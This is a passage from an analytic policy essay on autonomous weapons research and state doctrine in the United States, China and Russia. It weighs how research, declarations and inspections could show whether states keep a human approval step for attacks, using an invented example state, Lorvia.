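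*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) attributes part of the trouble to the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" and argues for updating the Pentagon's terms. Congress has been trying to define another vague phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and would require the weapon to record how it selected targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) presents these provisions as an attempt to spell out the phrase, while NOTUS reported that the bill still fell short of saying what that judgement would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the required features are useful but a weapon could have all of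 them and still attack without anyone's approval. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Has the directive changed?

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. The department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, although it could have issued one internally. Until it publishes a new version, outsiders have to treat the 2023 text as American doctrine.

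A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The letter does not show that the Pentagon intended either change.

The US armed forces have revised their separate doctrine on choosing targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state news agency story, relayed Western press reports about an internal document. Humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the document foresees a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik has obvious reasons to make the Pentagon look reckless, but a Joint Chiefs of Staff spokesperson confirmed the revision and attributed it to years of study. The wording is very close to China's, and both states can now describe a weapon that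 starts an attack by itself as being under human control.

### American programmes and the money behind them

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops and buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The request is about 240 times the initial budget, but it is not clear from the total how much would go to targeting software.

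The Pentagon is also creating a military headquarters for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that under a memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The mission statement does not mention human judgement, but mission statements are short, and the directive would still bind the command.

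The divergence is sharper in funding for testing. In the directive, the United States promises rigorous software checks and realistic field tests, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The individual services also test weapons, so the cut would not necessarily end testing. Still, it conflicts with a stated commitment more directly than any drone purchase does, because the United States has never promised to buy fewer drones.

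The directive requires senior officials to conduct a special review of some autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but outsiders cannot follow individual weapons through this process either. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An approved application would be among the best available signs of where American research was heading.

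Much targeting software may never reach that review. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons from the directive. Bondar and Mande argue that officials still apply the rules to the drone or munition, even though the software that directs it may choose the target. They want any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention to count as an autonomous weapon. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme. Maven combines intelligence to help staff find targets, and press reports that Sputnik repeated have linked it to the planning of American strikes on Iran. If people approve every target Maven suggests, it would not be an autonomous weapon even under the broader definition, but Bondar and Mande expect such software to act without an operator soon.

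### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive steps against the company, steps that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the June memorandum went further by barring companies from disabling models that the armed forces had already deployed.

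The dispute over Anthropic's safeguard only slightly raises the probability that the Pentagon wants fully autonomous weapons. A government that planned to remove the human approval step would object to the safeguard, but so might one with no such plan, because it would not want a supplier to decide which lawful orders its software may carry out, or to switch the software off during a war. The dispute is stronger evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option open. Anthropic's terms were also stricter than American doctrine, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so the Pentagon did not go back on its own policy by rejecting them.

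The dispute is unusual because both sides had to argue openly about a specific limit on the weapon's use. A laboratory paper on the same model would probably never have discussed that limit.

### Russia's refusals and its drones

At the UN talks, Russia has shown its position mostly by rejecting proposals. Kania lists it among five states that explicitly rejected a ban in 2018, along with the United States, Britain, France and Israel. At the conference in November 2026, it blocked the agenda on the first day. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), it reportedly objected on the last night to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither survived in the final text. The United States had also worked to weaken the draft, so it would be unfair to treat Russia's objections as a sign of sinister plans and American objections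 as ordinary bargaining.

Russia's known development work focuses on the war in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande describe the V2U, an attack drone that Russia keeps improving, as the closest anyone has come to a drone that plans its route, finds a target and strikes it unaided. Russia is also building Svod, software that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, in response to Ukraine's successful Delta system. Russian drone units already use a similar set of tools called Glaz/Groza, which grew out of requests from soldiers at the front.

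The CSIS paper is inconsistent about Russia's progress on autonomy. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy on the drone itself, but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". They may be using different standards of autonomy, but an observer cannot use both statements. The first is safer because the second supports an argument that the United States must hurry. They also describe Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind the West, although the American directive forbids no particular weapon.

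Outsiders learn about Russian drones largely from wreckage that Ukrainian specialists take apart. A captured computer can show that a drone carried recognition software, but it is harder to learn whether an operator had picked the target before launch. Ukraine also controls most of the evidence and has a strong incentive to say that the drones choose their own targets.

There is almost no gap between Russia's stated position and its work, but this should not reassure anyone, because Russia has renounced so little. States that make promises look worse when their statements are compared with their research, and China looks worse than Russia partly because it has said more.

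### Why the human approval step rarely shows in research

Recognition software takes an image and returns a list of detected objects, each with a position, a label such as "armoured vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One weapon might draw a box around the vehicle on an operator's screen and wait for a decision. Another might steer towards the vehicle if the score exceeds 0.9. Both can use the same recognition model, because the code that reads the list determines whether a human must approve.

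A research paper on such a model typically reports how many vehicles the model found, how many false alarms it raised and how fast it ran. Researchers can measure all of this without knowing who will act on the results, so the paper is equally likely whether or not the sponsor wants a person to approve attacks. A thousand similar papers would also provide no evidence either way, because their combined likelihood ratio would still be 1.

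Research on swarms and command software also doesn't show how much control a person will have over attacks. A swarm study can explain how drones divide up an area without colliding, but the same method could be used whether an operator approves each attack, approves the whole mission once, or does neither. Software that ranks targets produces the same ranking whether a commander reviews it or another program acts on it automatically.

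The conditions in which the weapon has to work provide better indicators. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam, so engineers want drones that keep working when the link fails. In one design, the operator chooses a vehicle while the link works, and the drone keeps tracking it after losing contact. In the other, the drone looks for a new target by itself. Both need a computer and recognition software on board, so finding these in the wreckage does little to show which design was used.

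The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a drone programme intends to remove the human approval step. On-board recognition might appear in 90% of programmes with that aim and 50% of the others. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the estimate to 31%. A written requirement that the drone choose a fresh target after losing contact might appear in 40% of programmes with that aim and 2% of the others, perhaps because of loose drafting. Finding that requirement gives a ratio of 20 and would raise the estimate from 20% to 83%.

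The speed a buyer requires can be just as revealing. If the buyer wants less than a second between detection and attack, a person cannot make the decision. Research on screens, alerts and operators' workload suggests that a person will be involved, since a weapon without an operator would not need it. The American directive requires an interface that operators can understand and use to activate and deactivate functions, so an observer could look for such research in American programmes.

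Staffing gives a further clue. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people. A thousand simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000, so any army that wants drones in large numbers has to use fewer people per drone. It could keep human approval by having one person approve attacks for many drones, but someone judging 100 attacks in ten minutes would have six seconds for each. The state could then truthfully report that a human approved every strike, even though the approval meant very little.

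These details appear in requirements, test plans and staffing tables, which armed forces seldom publish. An observer of a biological program might eventually see a building for filling munitions, but an autonomous weapon could pass from research to production to the battlefield without any visible change when its designers removed the person from targeting decisions.

### Five readings of a gap

Research that seems to conflict with a state's stated position has at least five possible explanations. Observers tend to suspect deception first, but the other explanations lead to different predictions.

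| Reading | What would be happening | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Leaders have ordered work that their public promise forbids | Secret orders, hidden tests, or an insider's account with independent support |
| Hedging | Leaders have not decided and want to keep the option | Prototypes without trained units or stocks; promises with conditions attached |
| Narrow definitions | The work is outside what the state has promised to avoid | The state's own wording, if it applies the same wording to rivals |
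| Uncoordinated agencies | Diplomats and armed forces follow different policies | Conflicting documents from different ministries; a correction once leaders notice |
| Research ahead of policy | Engineers have reached something the rules did not foresee | Work that predates the rules; officials asking for new rules; rules rewritten to fit |

For China, narrow definitions explain most of the apparent conflict. Its proposed ban covers only weapons that meet five conditions at once, which excludes almost any weapon a laboratory might realistically build. China's accusations against rivals could show whether it takes this definition seriously. If it accused the United States of building "unacceptable" weapons that had an off switch, it would be applying a broader definition to rivals than to itself, and the narrow definition would look like a cover.

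Kania offers a more suspicious explanation, that China uses ambiguity to put pressure on democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while avoiding constraints on itself. The Chinese military has a concept of legal warfare, which includes using law to restrict an adversary. Her explanation, which combines hedging with an attempt to mislead, is plausible. But the tenders are slight evidence against outright deception, because an army hiding forbidden work would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers.

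Poor coordination could explain some of the events of 2018. China had supported a binding treaty in 2016, left that support out of its April 2018 position paper, and called for a ban on use a few days later. The air force announced its swarm contest on the same day as that call. A government carefully planning to deceive would probably have chosen a different day. But officials who thought the two announcements were consistent would have had no reason to separate them, so the timing does not rule out the definitional reading.

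There are similar hints of division in Moscow. At the November conference, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing agreement to any negotiations. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. Negotiators often claim to lack instructions because it lets them refuse without giving a reason, so the statement is weak evidence of division.

American behaviour fits hedging. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence leaders have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The insistence on "any lawful use" keeps that option open, as does the directive, which permits autonomous weapons subject to review. Hedging is harder to recognise once a state trains units and buys weapons in quantity, and the new command is supposed to do both. If it orders large numbers of weapons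 that can attack without approval, the United States will no longer be hedging.

Research has also moved faster than American policy. The Pentagon began spending heavily and made Maven permanent under a directive it last revised in January 2023, and the White House ordered an update because AI was changing so fast. This is the most forgiving explanation for the divergence because it doesn't require anyone to have lied, but it can excuse too much. Governments decide what to fund, so a ministry that funds a capability for years before writing rules about it has already made a kind of policy.

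The public evidence on these three states can be explained without deception. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that secretly planned to remove human approval could publish the same papers and tenders as one that planned to keep it. The revised US directive should help show whether the United States is hedging or its research has moved faster than its rules. If the new text keeps the review before development and the Pentagon sends its new weapons through it, the delay probably happened because the rules lagged behind the research. If the text drops the review after the command has chosen its weapons, the Pentagon will have changed the policy to suit its purchases.

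## Could declarations make autonomous targeting research easier to read?

Research on targeting software rarely shows whether a person will approve each attack, so an observer might ask the state. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged declarations about their laboratories since 1987, and several researchers have suggested similar exchanges for military AI. Whether a declaration is informative depends largely on five conditions, which autonomous targeting meets less well than biology does.

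### Biology and targeting compared

| Condition | Biological work | Autonomous targeting |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed prohibition | Article I bans weapons by purpose, type and quantity | No specific ban, only the general law of war |
| A defined object to declare | High-containment laboratories, vaccine plants, outbreaks | No agreed definition of AI or of an autonomous weapon |
| A small set of sites | A few dozen laboratories at the highest containment level | Any office with computers, though far fewer test ranges |
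| Widespread honest reporting | About 60% of members, with military work often missing | No reporting system |
| A bearable military cost | May reveal a gap in defences | May show an enemy how to defeat weapons already in use |

A declaration gets much of its meaning from an agreed ban. If a state declares a vaccine plant and visitors find it filling bombs, the state has clearly broken the ban on biological weapons. No such ban covers autonomous targeting, so a state that declared a drone able to attack without human approval would be admitting to nothing unlawful, provided its soldiers could use the drone within the general law of war. But the lack of a ban also removes much of the motive to lie. Russia has renounced so little that it could describe such a drone accurately with hardly any diplomatic damage. The temptation to lie would be mainly for a state that had promised to have a person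 approve every attack.

States could agree to declarations without first agreeing on definitions. At a workshop held by the UN's disarmament research institute in May 2024, some delegates worried that AI has no clear definition and is not a single technology. Others replied that states had agreed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon, as Puscas records. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, faced the same problem in cyber security and agreed in 2013 to share lists of their national terms. A declaration on targeting could avoid the word "autonomous" and instead list the weapons that can find, identify, track, select or attack a target by themselves.

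Deciding which sites to declare is a more serious problem. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, points out that private companies lead the development of AI, and that armies may buy software that wasn't written for military use. A list of military laboratories would miss those companies, and adding them would make the list too long to be useful. Test ranges would be better to declare, because a drone that chooses its own targets eventually has to be tested on open ground with vehicles to look for. But simulation can replace some test flights, and an army at war can test at the front.

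Biological reporting reached a record high in 2024, but Puscas still called the returns "scant and inconsistent". She blamed unwillingness more than a shortage of trained staff, and noted that officials sometimes file wrong information because they are short of time or because two agencies have not coordinated. A new system for autonomous targeting would have the same faults and no history of participation, so for years a blank entry would be weak evidence of anything.

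The hardest condition to meet is probably limiting the military harm to the state that makes the declaration. A state that declares a biodefence project may reveal that it lacks a vaccine. A state that declares how its drones behave after losing their radio link tells an enemy what jamming would achieve, and armies are now using such drones in combat.

### A draft declaration

The biological forms still make a usable starting point. The table gives each one a counterpart, including the discontinued form D.

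| Biological form | Counterpart | What a state would report |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1: research centres | Laboratories and test ranges | The name, place and owner of each main targeting laboratory, and each range where weapons select targets in tests |
| A, part 2: biodefence programme | Targeting programmes | Aims, funding, staff, and which functions the software performs |
| B: unusual outbreaks | Incidents | Any test or attack in which a weapon struck, or tried to strike, something nobody had approved |
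| C: publication of research | Publication policy | Which subjects scientists may publish on, and which the state has classified since its last report |
| D: contacts between scientists | Visits and exchanges | Foreign observers at tests, and joint research on testing |
| E: laws and regulations | Approval rules and weapon reviews | When a person must approve an attack, who may waive the rule, what a weapon does after losing contact, and which weapons have passed a legal review |
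| F: past programmes | Past activities | Weapons the state has fielded that could attack without approval |
| G: vaccine plants | Drones and operators | Armed drones with targeting software in service, and the operators trained to use them |

Form G, which covers vaccine plants, is the loosest match. These plants matter in biology because a state could convert them to weapons production, but targeting software needs no plant. The closest indicator of scale is the number of drones per trained operator.

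The form should cover all legal reviews of weapons, not only those required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and the United States is not one, although it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

Puscas reproduces a 2013 checklist in which a UN expert group on outer space asked what a state should do under any such measure and what would show others that it had done it. The entry on test ranges does fairly well on the second question because satellites can photograph a range, but the entry on approval rules does badly. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note that outsiders cannot see a system's autonomous programming, and call this a major hurdle to checking compliance.

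### One state, two returns

Suppose Lorvia, an invented state, has promised that a person will approve every attack by its drones. It has one targeting laboratory, two test ranges and 5,000 armed drones with recognition software. Its navy also has an old gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. In one version, Lorvia intends to keep its promise and has trained 2,000 drone operators. In the other, the army plans to let drones choose new targets whenever jamming cuts the radio link. Its engineers are testing this at the second range, and Lorvia has trained only 100 operators.

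| Entry | Honest Lorvia | Deceptive Lorvia | Does the entry separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Lists its laboratory | Lists the same laboratory | No |
| Targeting programmes | "Vehicle recognition for drones" | The same words | No |
| Publication policy | Classifies performance data | Does the same | No |
| Past activities | Lists the naval gun | Lists the naval gun | No |
| Test ranges | Lists both | Lists both, but calls the second a navigation range | Only if someone observes the tests |
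| Incidents | Reports one drone that attacked the wrong vehicle in a test | Reports none | No, and the honest state looks worse |
| Rule after losing contact | Drones may attack only a target a person has approved | Gives the same answer, or leaves a blank | Yes, if lying is risky |
| Weapon reviews | Names the drone and states that the review assumed human approval | Says the same | Later, if the drone appears in a war |
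| Drones and operators | 5,000 drones, 2,000 operators | 5,000 drones, and either 100 operators or a false figure | Partly |

Most of the entries that most resemble those on the biological forms are useless for judging intent. The deceptive state can fill them in truthfully because both versions of Lorvia have the same laboratory and their engineers do the same work on recognition, so each of these entries has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

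The incident entry does more harm than good unless every state's incidents also become known some other way, because states that admit mistakes invite criticism while those that hide them appear careful. In biology, doctors and journalists often report an outbreak whether or not the government does. A failed drone test on a closed range has no such independent witnesses, although people mistakenly attacked in war would talk about the attack.

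Operator numbers are harder to fake, because 2,000 operators need instructors, courses and pay. If Lorvia had 100 operators for 5,000 drones, each would be responsible for 50 and would have only seconds for each decision in a large attack. But an honest army might have few operators because it never plans to fly many drones at once, so a low number is a reason to ask Lorvia about its plans but not enough to accuse it.

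The rule for drones that lose contact is most relevant to the promise, and its value depends on what happens to states that lie. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state like Lorvia is deceptive. Suppose also that 70% of honest states answer that their drones may attack only approved targets, and 30% leave the entry blank for security reasons.

| Situation | Deceptive states that give the reassuring answer | Estimate after that answer | Estimate after a blank |
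|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is likely to expose a lie | 60% | 18% | 25% |
| A lie would probably come out | 20% | 7% | 40% |

The declaration hardly changes the observer's mind in the first situation, but the same declaration is fairly good evidence in the second. A defector, a soldier's account or the record of how the drones behave in battle could expose a false answer, and a deceptive state would have to consider that risk before giving one. A specific answer is also easier to contradict than a vague one, such as Lorvia's promise of "appropriate" human involvement, which nobody could show to be false.

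Honest states would find this entry the most uncomfortable to complete, since it describes how their weapons behave under jamming. Disclosing it may do less harm than it seems, because an enemy facing drones that depend on a radio link will jam them anyway. Lorvia could also state its rule without explaining how the drone recognises a target or at what range the link fails.

Even a true answer could be out of date within a week, because engineers can change the rule with a software update. European states dealt with a similar problem for troop movements by requiring advance notice of large exercises. Lorvia could promise to give notice before loosening its approval rule, but it would be most tempted to break that promise in a war. The form also could not reveal that a state hasn't decided whether to keep its rule under pressure, because a state that keeps the rule today would be answering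 truthfully.

### What researchers have proposed

Most proposals for military AI would not fill in the informative entries, because they are mainly meant to prevent accidents. Horowitz and Scharre wanted to reduce the risk that two countries' machines would start a fight that neither government wanted. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz was later responsible for it. They offered their list as ideas to examine and did not advocate any of them.

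Several ideas in the CNAS study involve states describing their own conduct. Governments could publish how they test military AI without giving results for particular systems, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons without sharing the reviews. Military officers could meet their counterparts to discuss what an autonomous vehicle will do in a contested area. States could also agree a code of conduct. But better testing abroad could give an adversary more reliable weapons, and the officers' talks are hardest to arrange between the countries that most need them. A code might leave a country vulnerable if it cut its own programmes while others cheated.

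Another idea is an agreement on autonomous incidents, which would regulate how machines behave when they meet, much as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships. Its advantage is that other countries can watch what a drone does even though they cannot read its code. The precedents are mixed. The United States and China signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents.

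Horowitz and Scharre also suggest unilateral announcements, for example that an unmanned ship will fire back if fired on. A state gains from publishing that rule because the warning may prevent an attack. This is the opposite of Lorvia's problem with jamming, and it suggests that a declaration should begin with rules for peacetime encounters, which states have their own reasons to publish.

Another idea is to mark machines with paint, lights or radio signals that indicate how autonomous they are. A fighter pilot can show that a plane is armed by tipping a wing to reveal the missiles underneath, but a light meaning "a person is in control" proves nothing by itself, since a state can fit it to any drone. Horowitz and Scharre accept that markings would work only if states had strong reasons to use them truthfully.

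Puscas compiled ten suggested measures and asked the states at the 2024 workshop to score each from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. These are some of the average scores.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice and lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks about scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
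| Fund or train other countries' weapon reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts its own weapon reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

States were more willing to help others review weapons than to describe their own reviews. The gap is small, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. It still fits the Lorvia exercise, where the entries most useful to an observer are the ones an army would least like to complete. Even the measure on weapon reviews covers only methods and steps, so it would not identify any weapon.

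In a paper published by a consortium of European research institutes, Romansky looks for lessons for military AI in the European Union's AI Act. The Act does not cover military systems, but it requires developers of risky civilian products to document their testing and allow for human oversight. Romansky wants talks on military AI to move from agreeing principles to applying them, to sort uses by risk, and to include companies and outside experts. Romansky also recommends an oversight body that works with information. The biological reporting system has no body with a mandate to analyse its reports.

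Romansky also argues that information exchanges can achieve their aims without verification, by concentrating on behaviour and communication. That is true if the aim is to stop two honest governments misunderstanding each other, which a hotline can do without inspectors. It is much less true if one government is lying, as the 18% in the Lorvia calculation illustrates.

In an older proposal, the closest to the draft form, Egel (2021) suggested in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* that OSCE members exchange information about the features of partially autonomous weapons and their doctrine for using them. The OSCE has relevant experience, since its members' Vienna Document of 1990 combines annual exchanges of military information with on-site inspections, so a state that files a false return runs some risk of exposure.

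But that system deals with troops and tanks, which an inspector can count. The OSCE also excludes China, and two of its members, Russia and Ukraine, are now fighting each other with the weapons in question. Egel made the proposal a year before Russia's full-scale invasion. For now, it might work better among the European members that still trust one another. They could develop a form and get used to completing it, though they need declarations least.

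### What states have endorsed

Governments have signed several statements about military AI, none of which includes a reporting form. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to release appropriate information about how they are doing this, which is the closest any of these statements comes to a reporting requirement.

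Romansky's table, with figures from 2023 and 2024, lists 58 states that endorsed the Political Declaration, not including China or Russia. The declaration does not require a person to approve attacks. It sets no deadline or agreed format for releasing information, so a state that publishes nothing has not clearly failed to comply. An observer can learn little about a country's laboratories from its endorsement. The declaration also has no obvious champion now, since Washington has spent the past year resisting new commitments on the subject.

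A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China both supported a general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which just over 60 states endorsed, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome, whose principles included sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

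Support therefore fell as the wording came closer to a request for information. That may be a coincidence, because American policy had also changed with a new administration, and governments that attend a summit often decline to sign for unrelated reasons. Either way, the two countries whose targeting research worries other states most have not joined the latest commitment.

Broader statements attract more votes. In 2024 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and six states abstaining. The resolution invited states to submit their views. Such submissions add to the available doctrine but don't describe any programme.

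In November 2024, the United States and China also agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested such a promise three years earlier. They reasoned that a state would probably sign only if it already meant to keep people in charge, so other states would lose little if it cheated. By the same reasoning, we learn little from the promise that was not already likely.

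### The Review Conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members held a Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. ABC News reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such negotiations to start by the end of the year.

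Most governments agreed with them. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year instead of two. But the conference decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States could hold out for weaker wording, and Løvold recorded the text shrinking in stages.

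| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly specifying existing law |
| Friday night | Several versions | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
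| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of the drafting happened behind closed doors, so the account reflects a point of view. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes the same outcome. It quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty. Members will decide at a later meeting whether the instrument will bind anyone, and any of them can again refuse.

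In Løvold's account, none of these versions mentions declarations or any other exchange of information. The convention's expert group had already put such confidence-building measures on its timetable in March 2023 and again in 2024. But at the conference, governments focused on the form and legal force of the future document and barely discussed its contents.

The vagueness that disappointed supporters of a treaty leaves room for a declaration. An instrument of unsettled legal status could include a voluntary reporting form, which Russia and the United States might find easier to accept than a prohibition. Both have objected to binding rules, and Russia's 2022 working paper gave confidence-building measures a role in collective security. Some governments distrust the idea because it might appeal to states that have objected to binding rules.

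### Could declarations do harm?

Supporters of a treaty fear that states will offer information in place of limits. In 2022 ten delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, insisted that information-sharing measures should not replace a binding instrument, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, agreed. Pakistan argued that such measures make sense only against a background of binding rules. Britain said in 2023 that a treaty could not adequately provide the risk reduction and confidence that these measures offer, though it added that the measures did not rule out a treaty.

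The history of biological weapons declarations supports this fear only slightly. States have exchanged forms for almost 40 years and still have no verification system, but the forms did not cause that. The 2001 protocol failed over American objections to its cost and effectiveness, and countries that reported regularly were among its strongest supporters. A government that opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons is unlikely to need a reporting form as an excuse, because it can withhold consensus, as Russia did in November.

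If states report each year which of their weapons may attack without approval, such weapons may come to look like an ordinary class of equipment, like tanks. Biological declarations do not carry the same risk, because a state cannot lawfully have biological bombs to report. The risk would be smaller if the reporting form were part of an instrument that also contained prohibitions, but the conference removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate in its last hours.

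Declarations might also mislead their readers. Horowitz and Scharre warn that principles "ring hollow" when a state's conduct contradicts them, and that this can damage the principle itself, especially if other governments fail to object. They also think democracies would be more likely than other states to keep a code of conduct, because their bureaucracies check compliance. If so, a careful state could restrain itself because it trusted a declaration from a careless or dishonest one. The Lorvia figures suggest how much less to trust a declaration that nobody can test, but a minister reading 60 of them may not make that adjustment.

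Some entries would mislead unintentionally. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators of automated weapons have sometimes misunderstood them, which led to accidents, so an official filling in a form about a whole army's weapons could easily get one wrong. Outsiders might then treat the mistake as a lie. They might also trust a true answer but misread it, for example by thinking "a person approves the mission" means that a person approves each target. Horowitz and Scharre judge that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal. A form could reduce that danger by dropping the word "control" and asking what the person sees, what the person decides, and what the weapon does if the person doesn't respond.

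## Could outsiders check what a state says about its targeting software?

A state's declaration about how its drones behave after losing contact is informative only if a lie would probably be discovered. Observers therefore need a way to check compliance without relying on the state's word. Inspectors could study the targeting software closely and still not learn whether a person will approve attacks next month. They could learn more from sealed records of past attacks, but only after people had been attacked.

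Missiles are much easier to inspect than targeting software. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. To check compliance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that told them apart by their neutrons. Inspectors at a factory gate could miss software because it can leave by cable. Examining a drone's shape and weight would not help either, since these are the same whether or not it waits for human approval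 before it strikes.

### What inspectors could examine

| Item | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether this version can attack without approval | Whether drones in service run this version |
| Model weights, the numbers that training sets | How well the software recognises vehicles | Who or what acts on the result |
| Operator interface | What the operator sees and can approve | Whether the weapon waits for the operator |
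| Test records | Whether engineers tried attacks without an operator | Tests that the state left out |
| Engagement logs | Whether someone gave a command before an attack | How carefully that person decided, and any attack without a log |

Code is the most direct evidence, but a state can write it to be hard to read. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that even clear, well-documented software can be difficult to interpret. Finding an option to attack without approval is important evidence, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the option may be hidden or added later.

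Some hardware is easier to check. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections of which parts of a system its AI chips control. If the chip that recognises vehicles has no connection to the missile release, it cannot fire the missile, and inspectors can confirm this without reading unrelated software. The method works badly for small drones that carry their explosive into the target, because the chip that steers the drone also carries out the attack.

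The interface can also mislead. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the American directive on autonomous weapons relied on an operator "selecting" targets without defining the term. Selecting could mean placing a cursor on one vehicle, or only saying "Go" to whatever the software had found.

A model's weights reveal almost nothing about whether a drone needs human approval when separate code handles that step. The weights would matter more if a large model controlled the whole drone and had learned during training when to ask a person. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting neural networks do not provide evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive, so inspectors could not yet rely on those methods to check such a model.

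### An inspection and an update

Suppose Lorvia, the invented state that has promised human approval for every attack, lets inspectors choose one of its 5,000 armed drones. They read the code that handles attacks and find the approval setting switched on. In a flight test, the drone finds a truck and waits for its operator to approve an attack. When the inspectors jam the radio link, it flies home. Before leaving, they compute a hash of the software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.

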